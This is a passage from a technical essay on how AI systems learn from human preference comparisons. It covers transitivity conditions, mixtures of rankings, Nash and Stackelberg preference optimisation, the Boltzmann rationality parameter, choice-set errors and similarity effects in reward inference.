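At 60 per cent no such curve exists. The score difference between A and C is the sum of the differences between A and B and between B and C. Both are positive, so the sum is larger than either, and a rising curve must give it more than 75 per cent. This requirement is called strong stochastic transitivity. If a person usually prefers A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C at least as often as they prefer A to B, and at least as often as they prefer B to C. Davidson and Marschak show that scores can exist only if this holds, and that for three options it is also enough, apart from some ties. With more options, another condition is necessary. If a beats b at least as often as c beats d, then a must beat c at least as often as b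 beats d, because u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d) can be rearranged into u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d).

One way to loosen the model is to keep the scores but allow some pairs to be harder to compare. He and Natenzon (2023), in *Moderate Utility*, study the formula

P(A over B) = F((u(A) − u(B)) / d(A, B)),

where F is a rising curve and d is a distance that measures how different the two options are. They illustrate the need for it with an experiment by Tversky and Russo from 1969, in which prison inmates in Michigan judged which of two rectangles was larger. One rectangle was slightly larger than two others, which had equal areas. The inmates picked it 85 per cent of the time against the rectangle with a similar shape but only 67 per cent of the time against the one with a different shape, and they split evenly between the two equal rectangles. An even split means equal scores, so without the distance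 the larger rectangle should have won equally often against both. Yet the inmates were judging area, which is a single number for each rectangle. A failure of strong stochastic transitivity is therefore poor evidence that people are not judging a quantity.

Distances cannot account for a probability of 60 per cent for A against C, however. If the ratio of score difference to distance is s both for A against B and for B against C, giving a probability of 75 per cent in each case, the score difference between A and C is s · (d(A, B) + d(B, C)). The distance from A to C is at most d(A, B) + d(B, C), so the ratio for A against C is at least s and the probability is at least 75 per cent.

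A mixture of rankings does fit. Suppose the person draws a ranking at random for each choice, with probability 0.5 for ABC (best first), 0.25 for BCA, 0.15 for CAB and 0.1 for ACB. The rankings that put A above B then have a total probability of 0.75, those that put B above C also total 0.75, and those that put A above C total 0.6. Block and Marschak (1959) introduced models of this kind in *Random Orderings and Stochastic Theories of Response*. Economists call them random utility models because each ranking can come from a set of scores drawn at random. *Primary Facets Of Order Polytopes* (2015) notes that random rankings and random scores give the same probabilities for choices between two options.

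The person at 60 per cent has several reward functions, each with a probability, and no single one reproduces their choices. The probabilities in this mixture describe how the person varies, and more feedback does not make that variation disappear. A posterior over reward functions, by contrast, usually narrows towards one fixed reward as feedback comes in.

At 25 per cent the person usually prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each 75 per cent of the time. This is a Condorcet cycle, and no mixture of rankings can produce it. Any one ranking can satisfy at most two of the statements "A is above B", "B is above C" and "C is above A", so in a mixture their probabilities add up to at most 2. Here they add up to 2.25. Replacing P(C over A) with 1 − P(A over C) turns this limit into the triangle condition:

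P(A over B) + P(B over C) − P(A over C) ≤ 1.

Marschak examined such constraints in *Binary Choice Constraints on Random Utility Indicators*. According to *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms*, applying the condition to every triple is a complete test for up to five options. For larger sets, according to *Adjacencies on random ordering polytopes and flow polytopes* (2022), finding a manageable list of conditions appears infeasible because a related problem is NP-hard.

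Mixtures can produce weaker cycles. If the rankings A, B, C and B, C, A and C, A, B are equally likely, then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each two thirds of the time. A dataset that pools several people can therefore contain a cycle even if no individual's preferences do. Some preferences without a cycle also fit no mixture. If A beats B and B beats C, each 90 per cent of the time, any mixture requires A to beat C at least 80 per cent of the time, so no mixture fits if A beats C only 60 per cent of the time.

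In the derivation that Zeng and colleagues present, each draw of the random noise puts the options in some order, so the Bradley–Terry model is itself a mixture of rankings. A designer can therefore represent randomly varying choices with or without a single score.

The table compares the models. Its last column gives the share of cases each model fits if the three probabilities are drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 1.

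| Model | How often A may beat C, given 75% and 75% | Share of three-option cases |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry | exactly 90% | 0 |
| Scores with any rising curve | more than 75% | 1/4 |
| Score difference divided by a distance | 75% or more | 1/2 |
| Mixture of rankings | 50% or more | 2/3 |
| Preference function | any value | 1 |

The shares for the two score models with flexible curves follow from a geometric picture in *Is Complexity the Problem?* (2026), where each ordering of the options corresponds to a cube of probabilities. With three options, the six cubes fill three quarters of the space. Strong stochastic transitivity keeps only the third of each cube where the probability that the first option beats the last is the largest of the three pairwise probabilities, while He and Natenzon's condition removes only the third where it is the smallest.

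### Learning a preference function

A preference function gives the probability that a person prefers one option to another, without scoring either one alone. For options A, B and C, it can be a table of three numbers, one for each pair. For a chatbot, it is a network that takes a question and two answers together as input. Munos and colleagues suggest starting with a language model that can already choose between two answers and training it on human comparisons.

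The training is ordinary supervised learning. For each recorded comparison, the network predicts the probability that the preferred answer wins, and training raises the sum of the natural logarithms of these probabilities. If a fraction q of people prefer the first of two answers, and the network predicts that it wins with probability p, the average for that pair is q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p), which is highest at p = q. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the predictions therefore converge on the true fraction for every pair in the data, whether or not these fractions are consistent with one another.

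Turning a reward model into a preference function takes only a small change. *A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) describes a typical design in which a network computes a number U(x, y) for each pair, which is higher when people are more likely to prefer y to x, and the logistic curve turns U into a probability. If the designer requires U(x, y) to equal R(y) − R(x) for some function R, the result is the usual Bradley–Terry reward model.

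That requirement can cause large errors when preferences form a cycle. Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry scores reproduce each option's average win rate against the options in the data. In the 75 per cent cycle, if all pairs are equally common, every option wins half of its comparisons on average, so the scores are equal and the model predicts 50 per cent for every pair. If the dataset contains only A against B and B against C, the model fits both pairs perfectly but predicts that A beats C 90 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 25 per cent. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2025) uses a similar example to show that the pairs researchers happen to collect can determine which option looks best.

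A preference function has no such built-in distortion, but its output for pairs that nobody has compared is still a guess. Munos and colleagues acknowledge that with limited data or an imperfect network, its accuracy also depends on which pairs are common in the data.

### What replaces the highest score

With a reward function, the machine can look for the answer that scores highest. In the 75 per cent cycle there is no best answer, since each one loses to another three times out of four. Munos and colleagues replace the search for the highest score with a game. Two players each choose a policy, the two policies each produce an answer to the same question, and the first player's payoff is the probability that a person prefers the first answer:

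P(π ≻ π′) = Σ π(y) · π′(y′) · P(y ≻ y′), with the sum running over all pairs of answers y and y′.

Here π(y) is the probability that policy π gives answer y, and P(y ≻ y′) is the preference function. The second player receives 1 − P(π ≻ π′). The policy they want is

π\* = arg max over π of min over π′ of P(π ≻ π′),

which is the policy that does best against its most effective opponent. No policy can guarantee more than one half, because the opponent could copy it and tie. John von Neumann's minimax theorem of 1928 implies that some policy does guarantee one half. When both players use it, neither can gain by switching, which makes it a Nash equilibrium.

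In the 75 per cent cycle, suppose the policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities a, b and c. An opponent that always answers A wins 50 per cent of the time against A, 75 per cent against B and 25 per cent against C, so its average win rate is 0.5 + 0.25(b − c). To keep this from exceeding one half, the policy needs b to be no larger than c. Similarly, an opponent that always answers B requires c to be no larger than a, and one that always answers C requires a to be no larger than b. All three conditions hold only if a = b = c = 1/3. This policy never does worse than tie on average, whereas a machine that always gave the same answer would lose 75 per cent of comparisons to an opponent that always gave the answer that usually beats it.

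If C beats A only 60 per cent of the time, and the other two figures stay at 75 per cent, the equilibrium is about 42 per cent A, 17 per cent B and 42 per cent C. Each option's share is proportional to the winning margin between the other two, so B has the smallest share because the contest between A and C is the closest.

When the preference rates are 90, 80 and 60 per cent, the last being for A over C, the equilibrium is to answer A, because the person chooses A over each of the others more often than not. A reward model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair would also rank A first. In these cases the more general likelihood predicts the person's choices better but leads to the same answer.

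The two approaches can disagree even when there is no cycle. Suppose A beats B 51 per cent of the time and C 52 per cent of the time, and B beats C 99 per cent of the time. With equal numbers of each pair, A's average win rate is 51.5 per cent and B's is 74 per cent, so the reward model ranks B first, while the equilibrium is to always choose A. Supporters of the equilibrium can argue that C's weakness is irrelevant to a choice between A and B, but A's lead over B is so small that choosing B loses little, and a slight error in estimating that lead would change the equilibrium to B.

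Munos and colleagues claim that the equilibrium better reflects a population whose members want different things. In their example of three groups with cyclic preferences, a tiny change in group sizes switches the reward-maximising policy from always giving one answer to always giving another, while the equilibrium shifts only slightly. This contrast is weaker in practice because developers usually add a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, such as the model before this stage of training. With that penalty, the reward-maximising policy also gives a mixture of answers when their rewards are nearly equal.

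The Nash method uses the same kind of penalty. Munos and colleagues prove that the game with this penalty has exactly one equilibrium. *Structure from Strategic Interaction & Uncertainty* (2026) identifies it as a quantal response equilibrium, in which players choose better responses more often but not always. In their main training procedure, Munos and colleagues generate one answer from the current policy and a second from a blend of the current and reference policies. The preference function gives the probability that the first answer is preferred. After allowing for the penalty, training makes the first answer more likely if that probability is above one half and less likely if it is below.

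Munos and colleagues tested this method on summarising text, with a large language model as the judge. The judge preferred the best-performing version to a policy trained on a reward model about 60 per cent of the time. Another policy, trained only against the fixed starting model, beat that model 94 per cent of the time but beat the reward-trained policy only 15 per cent of the time, so a high win rate against one opponent is a poor guide to results against another. Munos and colleagues caution that the experiment is not a fair test of their method against reward-based training, because the two approaches used different learned models of preference. The experiment also does not show whether any gain came from representing cycles.

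### Later methods

Pásztor and colleagues have the players take turns. A Leader gives an answer, and a Follower sees it and tries to give one that people would prefer. The Leader's objective is

max over π of min over ω of the average of P(y ≻ y′), with y drawn from π and y′ drawn from ω(· | y),

where ω is the Follower's policy. The Leader gains nothing by randomising, since the Follower sees the answer before replying. In the cycle where C beats A 60 per cent of the time, the Leader answers A, which loses less often than B or C would against their strongest rivals. The Follower replies with C. If the user dislikes C as well, running the Follower again on C gives B. Pásztor and colleagues see this as useful when a model learns from many people's comparisons but has to satisfy one person, because a few attempts cover every option in the cycle. In their experiments on language models, the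 Follower outperformed both reward-trained and Nash-trained models, and the Leader did about as well as the Nash policy.

Koriyama and Liang object that the Nash objective optimises against the worst possible opponent, which may be too pessimistic for training a generative model. They propose a Markov chain, in which each step depends only on the current state. The chain moves from the current answer x to answer y with probability proportional to μ(y) · exp(U(x, y)), where μ is the reference policy. It tends to move to answers that people prefer to the current one, and its long-run distribution over answers is fixed. For the same cycle, with U as the log-odds and a reference policy that treats the three answers equally, this distribution is about 40 per cent A, 31 per cent B and 30 per cent C.

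The same table of preferences can thus lead to always choosing A, to a roughly even mixture, or to a mixture in which B is rare. A preference function describes what people choose, but when those choices form a cycle, the designer still has to decide what counts as a good response to them.

Koriyama and Liang also measure how far a preference function U(x, y) is from a reward by finding the closest sum g(x) + f(y) and recording the largest remaining error. If U is the log-odds, the error is zero when the Bradley–Terry model fits. In the 75 per cent cycle it is ln 3, as large as U itself, so separate scores capture none of the preference. When the error is small, the first step of both their method and a natural version of the Nash method nearly matches training on a reward equal to each answer's average advantage. The second step corrects for the part that scores cannot express, and later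 steps change little. A reward function is therefore a good first approximation when preferences are almost consistent.

General preference embeddings give each option several numbers instead of one. In the simplest version, A has the pair (a₁, a₂), B has the pair (b₁, b₂), and the log-odds of A over B are a₁b₂ − a₂b₁. If the second number is always 1, this becomes a₁ − b₁ and the model is Bradley–Terry. If the pairs for three options are points 120 degrees apart on a circle of radius about 1.13, centred on the origin, each option beats the next 75 per cent of the time. Two numbers per option are enough for this cycle, but larger sets may need more.

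### Bulk and new cases

In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) criticise reward functions for leaving out much of what people value, but do not think a bare record of comparisons is a good replacement. A list of comparisons between whole courses of events, or a probability distribution over such comparisons, would take up enormous space and give little guidance in situations it did not cover. They argue that reward functions are useful in practice partly because they are compact, and that a practical alternative should be too.

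The objection is right about a table of pairwise probabilities. Suppose we add a new option, D, to A, B and C, and D beats C 75 per cent of the time. Under the Bradley–Terry model, in which A beats C 90 per cent of the time, this one figure gives D the same score as B, so D should beat B half the time and A 25 per cent of the time. Without the model, the figure for D against C implies nothing about how D would do against A or B.

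It applies less directly to a network. The one that Munos and colleagues propose computes a probability from the text of two answers rather than storing a list, so it can give probabilities for answers that nobody has compared, and its size does not have to grow with the number of answers. But those probabilities depend on regularities it learned from its training data, and dropping the assumption of a single score removes one regularity that could have helped.

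He and Natenzon count the possible orders, from highest to lowest, of all the pairwise probabilities when the ranking of the options is known. With three options, their model with distances permits two thirds of the orders allowed when the only requirement is that majority preferences never form a cycle. The share falls to less than a quarter with four options and less than one seventeenth with five, and it approaches zero as options are added. A looser model excludes fewer patterns, so it needs more data to predict the next choice equally well.

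Comparing answers in pairs also takes more computation than scoring them. To find the best of 64 answers, a reward model evaluates each one once, while a preference function needs 2,016 comparisons to check every pair. Embeddings avoid most of this extra computation, since the network processes each answer once and simple arithmetic gives all the comparisons. They meet the demand for compactness but add an assumption about how many numbers each answer needs.

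### Whether the number returns

A supporter of the first view can object that these methods still use numbers. Koriyama and Liang assign a utility to each pair, and the Nash method trains the machine on a win rate. Whether these numbers are rewards depends on what they are assigned to and whether people's choices follow from them.

A utility for pairs gives no option a value of its own, so it is not a reward function in the disputed sense. If the pair values came from one score per option, the log-odds of A over B, B over C and C over A would add up to zero, because each score would be added once and subtracted once. In the 75 per cent cycle they add up to 3 ln 3. One could call each pair an "outcome" and its utility a reward, but every preference function has a reward in that sense, so the claim that a reward exists would be true whatever people prefer.

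A win rate is harder to classify. Against a fixed opponent, each answer has one win rate, and maximising it is ordinary reinforcement learning with that number as the reward. In the Nash method, however, the opponent changes with the policy. *Towards General Preference Alignment* (Hu, Bai and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to models that generate images, and defines a response's quality as its expected win rate against samples from the policy itself. In the 75 per cent cycle, all three answers have a win rate of 50 per cent when the policy gives them equally often. If the policy gives A half the time and B and C a quarter of the time each, C's win rate rises to about 56 per cent and B's falls to about 44 per cent, although the person's preferences have not changed. The win rate therefore measures how an answer compares with the machine's other answers, and a person's choice between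 two answers cannot be worked out from it.

Win rates and rewards can also favour different policies when a reward exists. In an example from Munos and colleagues, three answers X, Y and Z fit the Bradley–Terry model with scores 0, ln 2 and ln 9. Suppose the machine can use only two policies. One always answers Y, and the other answers X two thirds of the time and Z one third of the time. The mixture has the higher average score, about 0.73 against 0.69, but people prefer Y to the mixture's answer slightly more than half the time. This happens because Z's large lead counts in full towards the average score, but Z's chance of winning a comparison cannot exceed one.

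The best argument that a numerical reward returns concerns whole policies. Every policy has a worst-case win rate, and the Nash policy has the highest. If any quantity to be maximised counts as a reward, then this win rate is one. But it cannot be an average of rewards for individual answers, because an average is never higher than the highest value being averaged. In the 75 per cent cycle, always giving A, always giving B and always giving C each have a worst-case win rate of 25 per cent, yet mixing them equally raises it to 50 per cent. The worst-case win rate also fails to reproduce the person's preferences, since "always A" and "always C" have the same value although the person prefers C to A three times out of four.

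In practice the separation can be less clear. Hu and colleagues could not easily compute the win rates their theory required, so they trained on pairs of preferred and rejected images instead. Their training loss scores each image by how much more likely the new policy is to produce it than the reference and previous policies are, then applies the Bradley–Terry curve to the difference between the two images' scores. The method outperformed earlier ones on image generation, but each round of training still fits one score per image.

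## The view that the choice model carries the content: options, noise and similarity

Supporters of the third view can accept that a person has one reward function and never chooses in cycles. They argue that a reward function implies nothing about behaviour until somebody specifies how the person gets from wanting something to choosing it. The specification covers how often the person makes mistakes, which options they had, and how they treat options that are nearly alike. Under a different specification, the same choices imply a different reward.

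Direct preference optimisation (DPO) is a common way to train a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model. It scores each answer as β times the logarithm of the new model's probability of giving it divided by the original model's, then applies the Bradley–Terry formula to the scores. Suppose the original model answers A 90 per cent of the time and B 10 per cent, and an annotator prefers B to A three times out of four. With β = 1, DPO trains the model to answer A 75 per cent of the time and B 25 per cent.

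Dumoulin and colleagues show that such a result can be read in two ways. If the annotator judges how much each answer improves on the original model, the trained model matches the annotator's preference distribution, which favours A. If the annotator chooses by Luce's rule, that distribution is 25 per cent A and 75 per cent B, and training has combined it with the original model's distribution over answers. The comparisons and the trained model are the same in both cases, so only an assumption about the annotator can settle which answer the annotator's distribution favours.

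### Noise

The usual justification of the Boltzmann model starts from Herbert Simon's idea that people settle for options that are good enough. Jeon and colleagues express this as the condition that the average reward of a person's choices falls short of the best available reward by some amount ε. Many patterns of choice meet this condition. If three options have rewards of 2, 1 and 0, a person can average 1.5 by splitting their choices evenly between the best two, or by taking the best option three-quarters of the time and the worst the rest of the time. But a modeller who adopted either pattern would be assuming something they don't know, for example that the person never picks the worst option.

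The principle of maximum entropy is to choose the most spread-out distribution that has the right average, which means maximising −Σ P(c) ln P(c). Calculus gives the answer in one step. With one multiplier to keep the total probability at one and another, β, to keep the average reward at its required value, the maximum occurs where

ln P(c) = β · r(c) + constant,

and taking exponentials gives the Boltzmann model. In the example, β is about 0.83 and the probabilities are 61.6, 26.8 and 11.6 per cent. Each ε corresponds to one β, which is negative for a person who does worse than random picking.

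This argument concerns what a modeller should assume when they know only the average shortfall. It is not evidence that people choose this way, and a modeller who knows more, for example that the person overlooked an option, should use a different distribution.

It also leaves the value of β open, and a wrong value can lead the robot to the wrong conclusion. Suppose the owner who wants a clean rug, and goes around it 75 per cent of the time, makes 20 trips, 15 around the rug and 5 across it. A robot that correctly assumes β = 1, with a reward difference of 1.1 between the routes, becomes 93 per cent sure that the owner wants a clean rug. At β = 0.5 it is 88 per cent sure. At β = 3, an owner who wants a clean rug would cross it only once in 28 trips, so the five crossings count heavily against that hypothesis, and its probability falls to 3 per cent. More data of the same kind would make a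 robot that assumes β = 3 more confident of the wrong answer.

Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, give the general reason. If a person picks an option whose true reward is lower than the best by Δ, the likelihood of the true reward function is at most exp(−βΔ), which shrinks exponentially as the assumed rationality level β grows. In their simulated grid worlds, assuming too high a β led to much worse behaviour, while assuming too low a β did comparatively little harm, so they advise erring on the low side. Their claim that the true reward function is among the most likely ones for any assumed β, provided the person never errs, is too strong, because a reward function with the same best option and wider gaps between options makes the same choice more probable.

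### Options

Even if β is right, the robot can be wrong about which options the person considered. Freedman, Shah and Dragan (2021), in *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference*, describe a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because its flashy packaging catches the eye, and doesn't notice a cheaper packet with more peanuts. A robot that assumes the shopper compared the two will infer that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

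Jonnavittula and Losey (2020), in *I Know What You Meant*, consider someone who uses a joystick to teach a robot arm to carry coffee. The controls are difficult, and the best this person can do is spill three quarters of the cup. Suppose the robot has two equally likely hypotheses, that the person wants to spill as little as possible or as much as possible. Each quarter of a cup changes the reward by 1, and β is 1. If the robot assumes that the person could have spilled nothing, a quarter, a half, three quarters or all of the coffee, it assigns a probability of 0.12 to the person wanting to spill as little as possible. If it knows that the only real alternative was to spill everything, that probability is 0.73. The two calculations differ only in the options the robot assumes the person had.

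Freedman and colleagues tested such errors in simulated grid worlds with lava. A simulated person gave the best demonstration from a limited set, and a robot interpreted it as a choice from a different set. The researchers measured how much true reward the robot lost compared with a robot that knew the real set. The median loss was zero, since most errors were too small to change the robot's plans. The average loss was also close to zero when both sets contained the best demonstration. When the robot wrongly assumed that the person could have given a better demonstration than any actually available, the average loss was 0.23 if the robot's set also included all the person's options, and 2.06 if the two sets only partly overlapped. In one case the loss reached 24.7.

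The largest losses occurred because the person's choice could be the worst of the options the robot considered. For example, a person might pick the less bad of two long routes through lava. If the robot compares that route only with shorter, safer ones that the person never had, it infers that the person likes lava and long journeys.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a large choice set, because it is more likely to include options worse than the one the person chose. Jonnavittula and Losey instead recommend assuming a small one. They prove that, when a person always picks the best option they have, a robot that overestimates the set can become certain of a wrong reward, while a robot that underestimates it at worst learns nothing. In Freedman and colleagues' grid worlds, however, robots that assumed too small a set tended to be overconfident, whereas the proof implies that they should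 be too cautious. The proof assumes that the person is perfectly reliable, but the Boltzmann inference used in the grid worlds does not.

The number of options may matter less than which options are included. In both papers, the serious errors arise when the robot believes the person rejected options that are better than anything the person could do. Freedman and colleagues reduce the influence of these options by adding worse ones, and Jonnavittula and Losey leave them out. Their robot compares each demonstration only with versions of it that are noisier, take less effort or need fewer changes of input. They tested this with ten students who used a joystick to teach a robot arm three tasks that the controls prevented them from demonstrating properly. The robot estimated the intended reward more accurately than one that assumed people could give any demonstration. The sample is small, but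 the tasks reproduce a common problem with assistive robots.

A robot cannot easily discover the real set of options by watching, because people who are trying to teach avoid showing the bad ones. Jonnavittula and Losey calculate that if someone can either tilt a cup or flip it over, and β is 5, the chance of seeing a flip in 50 demonstrations is at most 29 per cent.

### Similarity

A modeller who knows which options a person had must still decide how to count them. Suppose there are two equally good paths around an obstacle, one on the left and one on the right. The Boltzmann model gives each a probability of one half. If the right side gains two more paths almost identical to the one already there, the probability of going left drops to a quarter, although the person's decision is still mainly between left and right. The economist Gerard Debreu raised this objection to Luce's axiom in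 1960, and later writers retold it with red and blue buses.

In *LESS is More*, Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020) tested the Boltzmann model on people. They recruited 80 participants online and excluded 3 who failed an attention check. One group saw two good paths, left and right, that were mirror images, and a bad path through an obstacle, which served as the attention check. In this group, 47.5 per cent chose left. The other group, of 37 people, saw the same paths plus two more good ones on the right. From the first group's choices, the Boltzmann model predicts that 23 per cent of the second group will choose left. The researchers' own model, LESS, treats the three right-hand paths as one option and so predicts 47.5 per cent. The actual figure was 41 per cent.

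The result differed statistically significantly from the Boltzmann prediction but not from the LESS prediction. But with 37 people, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way, and the test treated the first group's 47.5 per cent as exact although it came from only 40 people. Participants also favoured one of the three right-hand paths, which neither model predicted. The study is reasonable evidence that people do not treat every path as a separate option, but weak evidence for the particular correction in LESS.

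The LESS formula is

p(ξ) ∝ exp(R(ξ)) / D(ξ), with D(ξ) = ∫ s(ξ, ξ′) dξ′.

Here ξ is a trajectory and R(ξ) is its reward. The function s(ξ, ξ′) measures how alike two trajectories are in features such as their distance from an obstacle, and D(ξ) adds up this similarity over all the available trajectories. A path with many near-copies has a large D and therefore a lower probability. Taking logarithms gives

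ln p(ξ) = R(ξ) − ln D(ξ) + constant.

Under Luce's axiom, the logarithm of an option's probability is its reward plus a constant. LESS keeps the reward but adds a term that doesn't depend on how much the person wants the option. In the study, D was 1 for the left path and 3 for each path on the right. Suppose the person wants the right-hand paths slightly more, so that each has a reward of 0.5 and the left path has a reward of 0. LESS then gives the left path a probability of 38 per cent and each right-hand path 21 per cent, so the left path is the most likely choice even though the person wants it least.

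R(ξ) − ln D(ξ) reproduces the probabilities for this menu, so a supporter of the first view could call it the reward. But it changes when somebody adds or removes a near-copy, and a machine that maximised it would take the left path, which the person wants less.

The maximum-entropy argument can support either model, because entropy depends on how much weight the modeller gives each option before considering rewards. Giving every path equal weight leads to the Boltzmann model, while giving left and right equal weight and dividing each side's weight among its paths leads to the LESS predictions.

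The choice between them also affects what a robot learns. Under the Boltzmann model, the robot learns too little from a demonstration with many similar alternatives and too much from one with few. Bobu and colleagues had 12 people guide a robot arm carrying a mug, and ran the inference repeatedly with different random samples of alternative trajectories. When the robot learned from one person's demonstration of keeping the mug away from a laptop, LESS gave more consistent results for samples of up to 100 trajectories. When it pooled all 12 people's demonstrations, the Boltzmann model was more consistent. The researchers could not check which model was more accurate, because nobody knew the participants' true rewards.

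### Near-copies in feedback to language models

Most feedback to language models comes as comparisons between two answers. LESS makes no difference here, because similarity is the same in both directions, so the corrections to the two answers are equal and cancel. Similarity can still make votes more lopsided, because people can judge two nearly identical options on the few details where they differ. Votes were more lopsided, for example, when prison inmates compared rectangles of similar shape.

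Bakshi, Bose and colleagues (2026), in *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, looked for this effect in 1.8 million votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous language models. They fitted a formula like He and Natenzon's, with a multiplier k in place of division by a distance:

log-odds of i over j = kᵢⱼ · (sᵢ − sⱼ),

where sᵢ and sⱼ are the models' scores and kᵢⱼ depends on how closely the models are related. The Bradley–Terry model requires k to be the same for every pair. With k set to 1 for unrelated models, Bakshi and colleagues estimated 1.37 for versions of the same model, 1.26 for different sizes from one generation and 1.12 for other models from the same laboratory. A k of 1.37 turns a predicted win rate of 70 per cent into 76 per cent. For example, Llama 3 70B beat its smaller relative Llama 3 8B in 64.7 per cent of their decisive votes, but their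 results against other models imply only 60.3 per cent.

The effect persisted when the researchers changed how they handled ties, controlled for the topics of questions and allowed scores to change weekly. It also appeared in a smaller set of votes from 2025, though the estimate was less precise. Its cause is less certain. Similar wording predicted lopsided votes better than similar meaning did, which suggests that people were comparing surface details. But the same pattern could arise if voters differ in how much they care about traits that related models share.

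The error matters to a laboratory that wants to know whether its new model beats the old one, because ordinary scores put the odds between related models about 9 per cent too close to even on new votes. It barely affects the ranking of models, because most votes are between unrelated ones. The result doesn't automatically apply to reward models, because Chatbot Arena gives each model one score across many questions, while a reward model scores a particular answer to a particular question. In human comparisons of text summaries, Bakshi and colleagues found a k of 1.17 for pairs from the same model, but the effect was not clear in the part of the data used for training.

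To test Luce's axiom itself, the researchers had four language models choose among three answers. When a near-copy of one answer replaced an unrelated third option, it took votes mainly from the answer it resembled, and the log-odds of the other answer against that one rose by 0.10. When choices were compared within each question, the rise was only 0.03, with a margin of error that included zero. Part of the overall effect probably comes from related models doing well on the same questions. This failure of the axiom is milder than the bus example suggests, and the test did not use human judges.

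*Learning Correlated Reward Models* (Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues, 2025) studies people whose rewards vary from one choice to the next according to a normal distribution, possibly with correlations between options. It proves that comparisons of pairs can never fully reveal these correlations, but choices from sets of three can. Suppose two red buses and a blue bus are equally good on average. Every pair then splits 50–50, whatever the correlations. If the rewards of all three vary independently and equally, people choose each bus a third of the time when offered all three. If the red buses' rewards almost always rise and fall together and the blue bus's varies independently, they choose the blue bus about half the time. Bakshi and colleagues could use pairs to test for similarity only because they knew in advance which models were related.

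Near-copies also cause trouble when they are unevenly distributed in the training data. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, prove that adding a near-duplicate answer can substantially change the rewards that standard training produces. This happens because the fitted scores follow average win rates, which is why A, B and C all had the same score in the 75 per cent cycle. If a copy of C is added, A usually loses to both C and its copy, so A's average win rate falls to 42 per cent. B usually beats both, so its average rises to 58 per cent. B then has the highest score, although nobody's preferences have changed.

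If one person's choices fit the Bradley–Terry model exactly and data are unlimited, adding copies of an answer does no harm, because the correct scores still fit every pair. The problem therefore depends on the choice model being wrong, for instance because the feedback comes from several people with different tastes. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble many others, much as LESS does for trajectories. In a small case study with language models as annotators, adding copies changed the standard rewards considerably more than the weighted ones.

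### Length and mixed annotators

The link can even reverse a preference. The simulated annotator who favoured long sentences chose short ones about 97 per cent of the time under Luce's rule, but 5 per cent of the time after a correction for length. Suppose each word in a sentence has probability 0.1. A 10-word sentence then has probability 10⁻¹⁰ and a 40-word sentence 10⁻⁴⁰, so under Luce's rule the odds of choosing the shorter one are 10³⁰ to one. The correction, called length normalisation, divides each log-probability by the number of words, which makes the two sentences equally likely to be chosen.

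Dumoulin and colleagues found the same problem with an annotator modelled on sentences of all lengths up to 50 tokens. It preferred short sentences to long ones 99 per cent of the time under Luce's rule and 36 per cent after normalisation. They consider the normalised rule more realistic, and note that people's feedback tends to favour longer answers slightly. A lower β would bring the odds under Luce's rule closer to even but could never reverse them. Normalisation can reverse them because it in effect gives each sentence its own β, which falls as the sentence gets longer. Both rules assign every sentence a score, but working out which sentences the annotator's distribution favours also requires knowing the rule.

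A similar error arises when researchers treat two annotators' choices as one person's. In another simulation by Dumoulin and colleagues, one annotator liked iced coffee and the other liked hot coffee, and the dataset did not record who had made each choice. Training as if one annotator had made all the choices produced a model that served lukewarm coffee, which neither annotator liked. When the researchers repeated this with one annotator who preferred short sentences and one who preferred long ones, the model wrote many sentences of medium length. When a single annotator liked both short and long sentences, the same training correctly produced a model that wrote both.

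### How much a fitted β can absorb

Defenders of the Boltzmann model can reply that β can be fitted to a person's choices instead of guessed. If the person is short-sighted or clumsy, their choices will look noisy, and the fitted β will be low enough to keep the machine from relying too heavily on those choices. The exponential formula then serves as an approximation, even though the person's mistakes aren't random.

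Ghosal and colleagues tested this by giving simulated people a known reward function, fitting β to their behaviour, and then using it to infer other rewards. They simulated three biases. Short-sighted people undervalued later rewards, people with an "extremal" bias attended mostly to the most intense moments, and optimistic or pessimistic people misjudged how likely good outcomes were. A fitted β improved the inference over the common default of β = 1 for the first two biases but not for optimism. In many cases, a robot with a correct model of the bias still did much better.

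The failures had different causes. The β that fitted an optimistic person under one reward function often did not fit the same person under another, and when the bias was strong, no combination of β and reward described the behaviour well. The Boltzmann model easily described extremely short-sighted people, but many reward functions described them equally well, so a good fit did not show that the robot had found the right one.

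Fitting β separately for each type of feedback worked better. In a study with seven people, the controls made demonstrations difficult, while comparisons were easy. Fitting β improved learning from demonstrations but made little difference for comparisons. It helped especially when the robot could choose which type of feedback to request, because a robot that overestimates how reliable demonstrations are will keep requesting them. Underestimating β is also a problem, since the robot may not request comparisons that the person would answer reliably.

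*Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (Liu, Lu and Sun, 2025) lets β vary with information about the annotator, such as age or other demographic details, while keeping one reward function for everybody. β can be negative for people who tend to choose the worse answer. Only the product of β and the reward difference affects the probabilities, so reversing the sign of every β and every difference leaves the probabilities unchanged. Comparisons alone therefore cannot distinguish a group of reliable annotators from a group of contrarians with the opposite reward. The paper avoids this problem by fixing part of the formula for β in advance, so the method again relies partly on an assumption about people.

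The statistical survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* points out that giving each annotator a single β is limiting because β then stays the same in every context. Someone may be a reliable judge of recipes and a poor judge of computer code. More recent models let β vary with the type of question as well as the annotator. Even then, β cannot turn a preference for short answers into a preference for long ones unless it becomes negative, and it cannot restore an option that the person never saw.

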